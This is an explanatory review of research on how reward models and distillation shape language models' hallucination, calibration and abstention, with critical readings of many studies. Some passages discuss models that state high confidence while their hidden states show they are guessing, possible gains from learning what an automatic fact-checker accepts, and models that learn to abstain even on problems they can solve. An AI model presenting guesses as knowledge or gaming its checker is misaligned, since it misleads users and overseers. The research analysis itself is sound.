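Developers usually can't check every answer during reinforcement learning, so they train a *reward model* to score them. The reward model is a fine-tuned language model, and it may have to score a claim it knows nothing about. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, the model scored unfamiliar answers near 1, whether they were true or false. When all were incorrect, its scores for unfamiliar answers went toward 0.

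Reward model scores that are too high were expected to do more harm than scores that are too low. A high score for an invented birthplace encourages the language model to invent more, while a low score for a real one only teaches it to leave the birthplace out.

To test this, they trained Llama 2 to write biographies and summaries of book and film plots, using two reward models. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples, scored +2 for every fact that FActScore, an automated fact-checker, judged true and −3 for every one it judged false. The *standard* reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and the *conservative* one from answers written by Llama 2 itself.

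GPT-3.5 is the better-informed teacher here. Its answers contain many true statements that Llama 2 can't verify, and each gets a high score, so the standard reward model learns that unfamiliar claims are usually true. Llama 2's own claims about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false and get low scores, so the conservative reward model, built on the same base model, learns to penalize claims it can't verify.

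| Training of the answering model | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sentences from Wikipedia | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards stated at least as many true facts as the one trained only on Wikipedia sentences, and far fewer false ones, so its higher share of true facts did not come only from writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the Wikipedia-trained model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. Because FActScore was used for both the training scores and the final measurements, some of the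 improvement could have come from learning what this checker accepts.

### What the account predicts for a student

A teacher that answers nearly every question gives the student something close to the true-answers labeling. In the earlier example, the teacher answered 90 of 100 questions, and the student knew only 40 of the answers. The student copied the teacher best by answering five in six of the other 60 questions. By Kang and colleagues' account, this is the student's blind guess, and the student should do the same on later unfamiliar questions.

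How often the student abstains on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on how much less it knows than its teacher. If a larger student knows 80 of the 90 answers, the teacher abstained on half of the 20 questions unfamiliar to the student, so the student learns to abstain on unfamiliar questions half the time. A smaller student that knows only 20 answers learns to abstain on 10 out of 80, or one in eight. The same dataset would make the weaker student abstain less often on unfamiliar questions, even though it has more of them.

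This assumes that the student can't answer any of the questions on which the teacher abstained. If the teacher's gaps are unrelated to the student's, the abstentions work like the random labels. The student would abstain on about 10 percent of all questions, including 4 of the 40 it knows, and would still guess on 54 of the 60 it doesn't.

The account also predicts what the guesses will look like. If the teacher's biographies of obscure people always include a birthplace, a school and a first job, the student's will too. Training on more answers from the same teacher would not change this, but revising only the answers unfamiliar to the student should.

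Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task and tested it on questions of the kind it was trained on, so they did not test a student imitating a teacher's full range of answers. They also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Tests on newer models

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) made a similar comparison using two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both were trained on one benchmark of factual questions and tested on that benchmark and three others. Imitation training used the true answer to every question. One version of reinforcement learning scored an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer, and the other scored it 0. The table shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the models had no documents to consult.

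| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 32 / 53 / 15 | 23 / 61 / 16 |
| Imitation of true answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 21 / 79 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 37 / 63 / 0 | 29 / 71 / 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 31 / 21 / 49 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

These assistants had already learned to abstain on about 15 percent of questions, but training them to imitate a source that always answers stopped them from abstaining at all. Some of the damage may have another cause. The imitation-trained Llama fell from 83 to 16 percent on grade-school mathematics, probably because it had learned to give short answers without working through the problem. That could also have made it miss some factual questions that take several steps.

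Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining while giving Llama retrieved documents. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 put the break-even confidence at 25, 50 and 75 percent. As the abstention reward rose, the share of questions on which the model abstained went from 15.4 to 24.0 to 33.7 percent, and its hallucination rate fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. This ordering follows from Kang and colleagues' argument.

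Questions do not sort into familiar and unfamiliar as cleanly as the argument suggests. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers. The model was right on 70.1 percent of the training problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With the penalty set at 25 or 80 percent of that value, the model abstained on at most 3 percent of new problems.

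At four times the break-even penalty, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At this penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 90 percent, so the model should have kept answering those problems. Instead, it had learned to abstain in general. In their other tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how an update on one question changes a model's verdict on others. In one task, the verdicts on other questions changed almost as much as the verdict on the updated question. Updates that teach a model to abstain on hard problems could likewise make it abstain on easy ones.

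*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". The training method compares several sampled answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, many questions get only wrong answers and abstentions, so the method reinforces abstaining. Once every sample for a question is an abstention, the method has nothing to compare, and learning stops.

A good reward can also have little effect. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 504 questions for 252 updates, with rewards that penalized errors and allowed abstention, and found no consistent gain. They did not first give their models supervised training in abstention. Kang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from models already trained to abstain on 40 or 50 percent of questions, so there were plenty of abstentions to reinforce.

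### How a model represents what it does not know

Targeted abstention can work only if something inside the model differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for that difference in Google's Gemma 2 models using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

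Some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One fired on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues then increased these signals in the fine-tuned chat version of the model. Increasing the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question about unknown names. Increasing the known-name signal made it supply a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Since the signals came from the base model, they suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. They found similar but weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

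If a student already has an internal signal for which names it knows, it still needs training answers that connect this signal to abstention. A teacher that answers regardless of what the student knows doesn't provide them. Even with such training, the student may recognize a name without knowing the fact in question, such as where the person went to school, and still have to guess.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and found reason to doubt that the model relies on these particular signals. The signals did separate known from unknown names, and strongly increasing the unknown-name signal raised abstention on questions about unknown names from 33 to 79 percent. However, this increase pushed the signal far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage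 points, which could be chance.

They also copied the signal's natural value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. This reproduced only about 12 percent of the normal gap in abstention between the two questions, and the known-name signal reproduced about 5 percent. Copying a broader measure, the average difference in internal activity between known and unknown names, reproduced 89 percent of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. But removing it from questions about unknown names barely reduced abstention, so the model probably carries the same information in other places.

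Abstaining also seems to share internal mechanisms with refusing harmful requests. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), both involve a common commitment to refuse and separate sharply only in the final layers. A student that has learned its teacher's safety refusals, as Gudibande and colleagues' students did, may therefore already have much of what it needs to abstain.

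Dang and colleagues observed that attention to names weakened, which could be part of how a blind guess forms, since an answer that ignores the name nearly ignores the question. But their test questions were about people the model knew, so the guessing had spread to questions that the model should get right on Kang and colleagues' account. The damage was worst when every training fact of one kind was unfamiliar, perhaps because looking up the name then didn't help with any training question of that kind, although it still helped with other kinds. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main results on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

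## How imitation affects calibration and honesty

A student that answers an unfamiliar question can go wrong in its probabilities, in the confidence it states, and in what it asserts. In the small-town theater example, suppose the student can narrow the opening date only to twenty equally likely years. If it gives 1923 a probability of 0.9, its probabilities are miscalibrated. If it gives 1923 the correct 0.05 but writes "95 percent" when a user asks how sure it is, its stated confidence is miscalibrated. If it writes "It opened in 1923" without expressing doubt, it asserts something it has no grounds to believe, even if its probabilities are correct and nobody asked for a percentage.

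Imitation has different effects on the student's probabilities, its stated confidence and its assertions, so a developer who checks only one can miss problems in the others. The log loss pulls the student's probabilities toward the frequencies in the teacher's text. It pulls the student's stated confidence toward what a teacher would have stated, which is high when the teacher knows the answer. By the marginalization argument, it also makes the student assert answers whenever the teacher does.

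### When an unsupported assertion is dishonest

A lie is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. A student that names the wrong year is probably not lying, since it is trained to match a teacher's text and gets no reward for misleading the reader. But people also call it dishonest to present a guess as knowledge. A tour guide who has no idea when the theater opened but confidently tells visitors "1923" has been dishonest, even if 1923 is correct.

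A student model can be called dishonest, without any assumption about its intentions, if something inside it distinguishes the facts it knows from those it doesn't and it answers without hedging regardless. In Schulman's account of fine-tuning, a student meets both conditions because it learns to disregard its own estimate of what it knows.

On the opposing view, the student's false answer is only a mistaken prediction of what a teacher would write. It holds that the student cannot betray a reader's trust because it does not understand that it is trusted, and that an internal signal that tracks what the network knows is not a belief. This view is clearly right about some false answers. A student that learned a popular myth in pretraining, or copied a wrong date from its teacher, can repeat the falsehood while all its internal signals agree with it.

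The dispute is partly about words, but it also depends on whether the model has usable information that its answer is a guess, which researchers can check. Without that information, the model cannot single out the answer for a warning.

### Learning confidence from a teacher that sees the solution

The mismatch in stated confidence is easiest to study when the teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The student saw only the question, while the teacher also saw *privileged context*, such as a worked solution. They trained the student by on-policy distillation with a reverse KL loss, which applies to every token the student writes, including the confidence number. Because the teacher has the solution, it assigns high probability to numbers near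 1, and the student learns to write them too.

Let *R* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's chance of being right is μ(*x*), the probability that *R* = 1 given only the question *x*. The teacher's is μ_T(*x*, *z*), the probability that *R* = 1 given *x* and the context *z*. A calibrated student would state μ(*x*). Zhang and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why a student trained by imitation states a higher probability.

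One concerns the *information gap*. If the context says anything about correctness that the question does not, or in symbols *I*(*R*; *Z* | *X*) > 0, then no function *g* of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best such function under squared error is μ(*X*), and some error always remains:

min_*g* E[(μ_T(*X*, *Z*) − *g*(*X*))²] = E[Var(μ_T(*X*, *Z*) | *X*)] > 0.

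Suppose that half of the contexts raise the chance of a right answer to 0.9 and half lower it to 0.1. A student that cannot see the context does best by stating 0.5, which has an average squared error of 0.16 against those two probabilities. Since 0.5 is also the student's real success rate, the information gap alone would make its confidence less informative than the teacher's but not too high.

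Another proposition describes *entropy collapse*. Entropy, written *H*, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If the context helps to determine the answer *A*, meaning *I*(*A*; *Z* | *X*) > 0, then the teacher's distribution is on average narrower than the spread of answers given the question alone:

E[*H*(π(*A* | *X*, *Z*))] < E[*H*(*A* | *X*)],

where π is the model's distribution over answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reverse KL forces the student to become just as narrow. The inequality is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a student cannot tell two questions apart, and the right answer is A for one and B for the other. The teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 each time. The student's average reverse KL is lowest when it gives A and B 0.5 each, which leaves its entropy at 0.69, against 0.06 for the teacher. The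 teacher's certainty points in opposite directions on the two questions and cancels out.

The teacher states a confidence near 1 whether the answer is A or B, so the examples all push the student's stated confidence toward 1 and their effects do not cancel out. A student can therefore keep well-calibrated probabilities over the answers and still learn to say that it is almost certain.

The remaining proposition, on *optimism bias*, explains why the error is upward. Developers pick contexts that help, such as correct solutions. If such contexts never lower the teacher's expected chance of success below μ(*X*) and raise it for at least some questions, then

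E[μ_T(*X*, *Z*) − μ(*X*)] > 0, with *Z* drawn from the helpful contexts.

If a student solves 45 percent of problems alone and 95 percent with a solution in view, the teacher's success rate overstates the student's by 50 points. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the contexts help, but that assumption is realistic, and it explains why an information gap leads to overconfidence. If the contexts came from the distribution in the information-gap proposition, the teacher's chance of success would average exactly μ(*X*), and there would be no bias.

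None of the three propositions covers the fact that the teacher scores the confidence number after reading the student's own answer, which may be wrong. A teacher that has the solution could notice the mistake and favor a low number. This may not happen, though, because the worked solution in one of the paper's sample prompts ends with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher can copy.

### Confidence rose while the gap shrank

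Zhang and colleagues tested two methods. SDFT, from Shenfeld and colleagues, shows the teacher a reference solution. SDPO has the model attempt each problem several times and shows the teacher a successful attempt. The students were two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and the tasks were answering multiple-choice chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a user's request. Each cell gives mean stated confidence and accuracy in percent, and the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

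| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 / 31.0 / +58.7 | 97.2 / 49.1 / +48.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 / +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 / +32.4 | 99.6 / 67.6 / +32.0 | 97.3 / 66.2 / +31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 / 33.8 / +49.3 | 88.2 / 45.2 / +43.0 | 94.9 / 63.0 / +31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 / +36.7 | 98.1 / 67.6 / +30.5 | 98.5 / 68.0 / +30.5 |

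Zhang and colleagues measure overconfidence as the gap between confidence and accuracy. Distillation narrowed this gap in all eight of their comparisons, although they write that it widened it. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972, but the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points because accuracy rose by 18.1 points and confidence by only 7.5. Distillation still raised confidence in every case, even where accuracy hardly moved, and left it much too high in most of them.

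A model that is already 89.7 percent confident can gain at most 10.3 points of confidence, so any larger gain in accuracy must shrink the gap between the two. Most of the overconfidence was present before distillation. The changes for Qwen3-8B on tool use are too small to interpret, because the SDFT accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 68 questions, where one answer changes accuracy by 1.5 points.

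The evidence for the stronger claim is better when the training and test subjects differ. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo became more confident on science questions without becoming more accurate. Its mean confidence rose from 83.1 to 90.3 while its accuracy fell slightly, from 33.8 to 32.9 percent, so the gap between them grew from 49.3 to 57.4 points. The gap also grew in the other three tests of this kind, but by less than a point.

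A single average can also hide whether a model's stated confidence is useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always states 1.0 scores zero. SDFT cut Qwen3-8B's score on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085. When the model trained on science and then on tool use, the score was 0.000 and the mean confidence was 99.9 percent, so users could learn nothing from its confidence. But distillation did not always lower the score. SDFT raised it in two of the four settings, and SDPO raised it in all four.

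The paper also claims a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", that more capable models remain overconfident. Its test of twelve large models on the same science questions does not support a law. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 71.9 percent accurate and 99.7 percent confident, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 56.7 percent accurate and 100 percent confident. But Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and mean confidence were both 83.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, at 63.3 percent accuracy and 60.8 percent confidence. The developers of the commercial models do not disclose how they trained them, so the test cannot show whether distillation caused the overconfidence of the rest.

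### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

The weakness of these claims does not count against the paper's remedy, which addresses a real fault in the training target. Zhang and colleagues keep the teacher's guidance on the answer but replace its guidance on confidence. The student answers each training question *K* times without help, an automatic checker marks each answer, and the share of right answers becomes the target:

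μ̂(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ *R*(*x*, *a*ₖ),

where *a*ₖ is the student's *k*-th answer. If the student gets three out of eight right, the target is 0.375. This number replaces the confidence in the student's answer and any confidence number in the teacher's context, so the teacher no longer has a 1.0 to copy. Distillation then proceeds as before. The researchers recompute the success rate during training, because a rate they measured at the start would soon be too low for an improving student.

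The table shows the overconfidence gap, in points, with and without the replacement. A negative number means that the student was underconfident.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with replacement | SDPO | SDPO with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | +48.1 | −11.8 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | +32.0 | −0.7 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | +43.0 | +8.1 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
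| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | +30.5 | +17.0 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

The replacement brought the gap between mean confidence and accuracy closer to zero every time, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. On Qwen3-8B's science answers, reinforcement learning that penalizes miscalibration did about as well on calibration as SDPO with the replacement, but its accuracy was only 65.8 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for SDPO. Even with the replacement, Olmo was still clearly overconfident, and Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science after SDFT, with a mean confidence of 38.2 percent and an accuracy of 50.0 percent.

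With only one attempt (*K* = 1), the target is always 0 or 1, so the student is never trained to write an intermediate number and stays overconfident. Eight attempts allow nine different targets, and Zhang and colleagues found little benefit from more than eight attempts.

Where no automatic checker exists, the confidence target is the rate at which the student's attempts agree with an answer that the teacher wrote with access to the solution. Comparing the attempts only with each other would fail when the student has learned a misconception, because eight identical wrong answers would get a target of 1 rather than 0. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, this version was almost as well calibrated as the one with the checker.

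The paper presents the result as a general skill of reporting uncertainty, but its transfer tests support this only in part. After training with the remedy on tool use, Olmo was 75.2 percent confident on science questions and 38.1 percent accurate. This gap of 37 points was smaller than the untrained model's 49 but still very large. Qwen3-8B, trained on science and tested on tool use, had a gap of 30.7 points, compared with 32.4 before training.

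The remedy also changes only the stated confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a verse from the Book of Proverbs, and the model has to write the request to a Bible database. The students trained with and without the remedy both wrongly filled in optional settings that the user had not asked for. The student trained without it gave its confidence as 1.00, and the student trained with it gave 0.10. A program that reads the confidence could hold the second student's request for a person to check, but a reader who saw only the request would have no warning.

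### Overconfidence that comes from the teacher

A teacher with no solution in its prompt can pass on overconfidence in its token probabilities as well as in words. Whether it does depends on how much of its distribution the student sees. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pretrained students with 198 million parameters, some on the teacher's soft labels and others only on its *top-1* token, the one it gave the highest probability.

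The students that learned from soft labels were well calibrated on real text, as their teachers were, and more training improved their calibration. The students that learned from top-1 tokens were overconfident, and more training made them worse. The theater example shows why. Suppose a teacher correctly gives 1911 a probability of 0.5, 1923 0.3 and 1908 0.2. Its top-1 answer is always 1911, so a student that learns only from that answer will move toward giving 1911 a probability of 1, even though it is right half the time. Busbridge and colleagues confirmed by measurement that such students are instead well calibrated about which token their teacher will rank first.

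Top-1 training is harsher than imitating sampled answers, and resembles imitating a teacher that always writes its most probable token. These experiments also measured how well the students predicted the next token of web text during pretraining, which is fairly different from answering factual questions.

Soft labels can pass on a teacher's bad calibration as well as its good calibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into an 86-million-parameter multiple-choice classifier for AQuA-RAT. This dataset contains algebra problems with five options each, so a blind guess is right 20 percent of the time. Confidence here means the probability a model gives to its chosen option.

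| Source of the soft labels | Teacher or probe: confidence / accuracy | Student: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own output | 74.5% / 44.7% | 48% / 26.6% |
| A probe on the teacher's internal activity | 52% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 29.4% |

A *probe* is a small model trained to read information from a larger model's internal activity. This one was trained on the right answers to predict the correct option. When the student learned from the teacher's own probabilities as soft labels, it had an overconfidence gap of about 21 points, compared with about 30 for the teacher. When it learned from the probe's better-calibrated probabilities, its gap was only 6 points. The student and the problems were the same, so most of the 21 points came from the labels. Brown and Russell have no comparable confidence figure for a student that learned from the correct answers alone, so we can't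 tell how overconfident such a small classifier would be without a teacher.

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) follow Kalai and colleagues in arguing that a model is encouraged to guess when reinforcement learning rewards only right answers. They hypothesize that distillation then passes this habit to the student, so that the student guesses about facts it doesn't know.

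To see whether a company could protect its model from copying, the researchers trained teachers to stay accurate while becoming hard to learn from. One such teacher, based on Gemma-3-12B, answered 79.1 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly, about the same as before this training. The score of its student, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 68.9 to 27.6 percent. When the researchers read the failures, they often found fluent but false answers, especially to questions that required factual knowledge.

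Zhan and colleagues point to a large gap between two scores as a consistent sign of this kind of failure. One score counts a question as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right, and the other only if the majority answer is right. On their hardest knowledge benchmark, the misled Gemma student scored 40.1 percent on the first and 5.8 percent on the second. But it had scored 46.2 and 12.9 percent before distillation, a gap of almost the same size. The paper also doesn't report the students' confidence alongside these results. The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate a habit of guessing from a general collapse in ability.

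They also tested ordinary teachers, and the results are more troubling. They gave teachers right and wrong answers that a student had written to the same question, and computed the distillation loss for each. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the wrong answer had the lower loss for 65.6 percent of questions on the same benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the figure was 59.7 percent. On-policy distillation from these teachers would often penalize a student more for a right answer than for a wrong one.

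### Soft labels and unfaithful summaries

Some evidence suggests that distillation reduces hallucination. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, start from the idea that ordinary training labels make a model overconfident by treating one next word as right and all others as wrong, and that soft labels from a larger teacher cause less overconfidence.

Researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a public set of instructions, with and without soft labels, and then had them summarize news articles. An automatic checker judged how well each article supported its summary. On XSUM, a set of BBC articles, soft labels at their strongest setting raised the score from 73.8 to 76.2 percent for Llama 2, from 79.2 to 80.9 for Llama 3.1, and from 76.0 to 77.6 for Qwen2.5. The gains are small, and the scores for Llama 2 varied by more than a point between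 runs. A second measure, which looks for unsupported passages by examining the model's attention, improved for Qwen2.5 but fell from 91.2 to 89.7 percent for Llama 2 on the same articles.

The result does not conflict with the argument about missing facts, because Nguyen and colleagues measured faithfulness, as in the InstructGPT chart. A student with the whole article in its prompt is not missing any facts. The experiment also compares two kinds of label and does not test whether the student could recall the facts in its training answers. It supports using soft labels where developers can get them, which fits the findings of Busbridge and colleagues, but it leaves open whether a student trained on them would invent fewer birthdays.

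### What a model carries internally and what it states

Whether flat guessing is dishonest in the tour guide's sense depends on whether the model has information that it leaves out of its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such information in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options and recorded two measures of its confidence, the probability of the chosen option and a verbal rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain" that the model gave in a separate step. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer.

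The models' stated confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, beyond what the probabilities predicted. Kumaran and colleagues could also read Gemma's internal activity. They decoded it just before the answer and found that both kinds of confidence capture only part of a richer internal signal.

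To test whether the signal affects behavior, they changed it in the same model. They took 25 questions that the model answered correctly and confidently and 25 that it answered correctly but unsurely, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets. Adding this difference while the model answered new questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. The prompt had told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use its confidence when invited to decline, but not that it does so when a user simply asks a question.

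In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that two reasoning models stated with the estimates of a probe. The probe read each model's *hidden state*, the numbers that represent the text so far, between the end of the reasoning and the answer. They trained the probe on 10,000 questions from one benchmark, TriviaQA, and asked the models 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks, ten times per question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is perfect.

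| Benchmark | Accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On SimpleQA, the model was wrong more than 90% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 66 points on average. The probe was off by 7.5 points, although it was not trained on that benchmark. So the model's hidden state contained a good estimate of how likely it was to be right, but its stated confidence had little relation to that estimate.

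The probe was much worse at telling a right answer from a wrong one when both were answers to the same question. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. The signal mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. That distinction matters more for honesty, because the model may have no way of knowing that 1923 is the wrong year, but its hidden state can still show that it is guessing about the theater.

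These results weaken the view that wrong answers stated without hedging are only errors, at least for questions the model is unlikely to get right. They don't refute it, because the probe, which researchers trained on right and wrong answers, may detect information that the model has never learned to use. Neither study compared a student before and after it imitated a better-informed teacher, so the results don't show how much of the difference between internal and stated confidence comes from imitation.

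Xi and colleagues then used distillation to close the gap. They had Qwen3-14B write 20 answers to each training question, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on these answers. Another model filtered out answers whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. The calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average on the other benchmarks. When they fine-tuned on the same kind of answers without replacing the numbers, the student remained almost as miscalibrated as the original model.

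Xi and colleagues also tried a version of the target that Zhang and colleagues use, the share of the model's own attempts that were right. This share estimated accuracy better than the probe did, but it trained a less well-calibrated student. Xi and colleagues explain this with the same idea as the argument about unfamiliar facts. The probe's score comes from the hidden state, so the student has the information it needs to reproduce the score on new questions. A measured success rate also varies in ways that the hidden state does not reflect, and the student can only memorize that variation.

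## Teaching the student to say it does not know

Zhang et al. and Xi et al. corrected the confidence score that a student gives with its answer, but the student still answers even when it has little basis for doing so. Developers can instead train the student on *abstention data*, in which "I don't know" replaces any teacher answer that states a fact the student doesn't know.

### Building abstention data

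Developers start with questions that have reference answers and a student they have not yet fine-tuned on those questions. They ask the student each question several times and compare its answers with the reference. If the student is usually right, they pair the question with the correct answer. If it is usually wrong, they pair it with a refusal, such as "I don't know when the theater opened." They then fine-tune the student on all the pairs with the ordinary log loss, which now favors a refusal on the questions the student can't answer.

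Asking the student each question only once gives many wrong labels. If the student gets a question right 70 percent of the time, a single attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing a refusal label for a fact the student mostly knows. Taking the majority of nine attempts lowers that chance to about 10 percent. If the student gets a question right 20 percent of the time by luck, a single attempt wrongly keeps the answer 20 percent of the time, while a majority of nine does so only 2 percent of the time.

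Developers also choose the cutoff. As with rewards for abstaining, the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A cutoff of 0.5 may be enough for trivia, but 0.9 would be safer for questions about drug doses, and it would make the student decline much more often.

The refusals have to go on the questions that the student can't answer, rather than the ones that the teacher can't. In the earlier example with 100 questions, copying the teacher's refusals would put "I don't know" on only 10 of the 60 questions that the student can't answer. If developers test the student first, they can put it on all 60. Kang and colleagues showed with random labels that adding refusals without regard to what the student knows doesn't help. However, developers have to repeat the test on all the questions whenever they switch to another base model.

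### LLaMA 7B with its own labels and a larger model's

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, directly tested whether it matters which model's knowledge determines the labels. The student was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the better-informed model was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used 80% of the TriviaQA questions for training and the remaining 17,524 for testing.

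Each base model completed every training question once. If the completion contained an accepted answer, the question was labeled with the correct answer, and otherwise with "I don't know". For the question of where the 1988 Breeders' Cup horse races took place, the completion "Churchill Downs" led to an answer label and "California" led to "I don't know". The answers in both label sets came from TriviaQA's list, so the sets differed in which questions were labeled "I don't know". Wee and Baghdadi then fine-tuned copies of the 7B model on each set and tested them after each of five epochs.

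| Epoch | 7B's own labels: right / wrong / abstained | 13B's labels: right / wrong / abstained | Selective risk, own labels | Selective risk, 13B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,205 / 675 / 9,644 | 8,390 / 1,168 / 7,966 | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 7,019 / 1,072 / 9,433 | 7,904 / 1,546 / 8,074 | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 7,362 / 704 / 9,458 | 7,495 / 1,459 / 8,570 | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 7,016 / 643 / 9,865 | 7,887 / 2,150 / 7,487 | 8.4% | 21.4% |
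| 5 | 6,614 / 426 / 10,484 | 7,475 / 1,134 / 8,915 | 6.1% | 13.2% |

The student trained on the larger model's labels gave more wrong answers at every epoch, 125 percent more on average, but it also gave more right ones. At the fifth epoch it attempted 8,609 questions and got 13 percent of them wrong, while the student trained on its own labels attempted 7,040 and got 6 percent wrong. The larger model's labels thus led to 1,569 extra attempts, which added 861 right answers and 708 wrong ones. About 45 percent of the extra attempts were therefore wrong, more than seven times the error rate of the student trained on its own labels. The share of extra attempts that were wrong ranged from 29 percent at the first epoch to 85 percent at the third, and was 50 percent over all five.

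Wee and Baghdadi conclude that the result confirms the hypothesis, but the two label sets differ in both the number of refusals and their placement. The 13B model knows more, so its labels contain fewer refusals, as they acknowledge. A student trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse less often, even if those refusals are in sensible places. A cleaner test would ask the 13B model each question many times and replace its least certain answers with refusals until both label sets had the same number. If the student still made more mistakes with the 13B labels, the placement of the refusals would be the cause. Kang and colleagues did hold the number fixed and found that placement matters, but they placed their refusals at random. A 13B model's gaps probably overlap heavily with a 7B model's, so placement could matter much less here.

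This uncertainty matters less to a developer deciding whose labels to use, because a teacher that knows more will always refuse less. A bigger problem for Wee and Baghdadi's conclusion is that the larger model's labels were not clearly worse. The 861 extra right answers outweigh the 708 extra wrong ones if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.2 times the reward for a right one. If the penalty is 1.5 times the reward, as in Kang and colleagues' reward schemes, the student's own labels do better. One reason the larger model's labels were not clearly worse may be that the 7B model had only one attempt at each question, which must have led to refusal labels for many facts it would have given correctly on another try.

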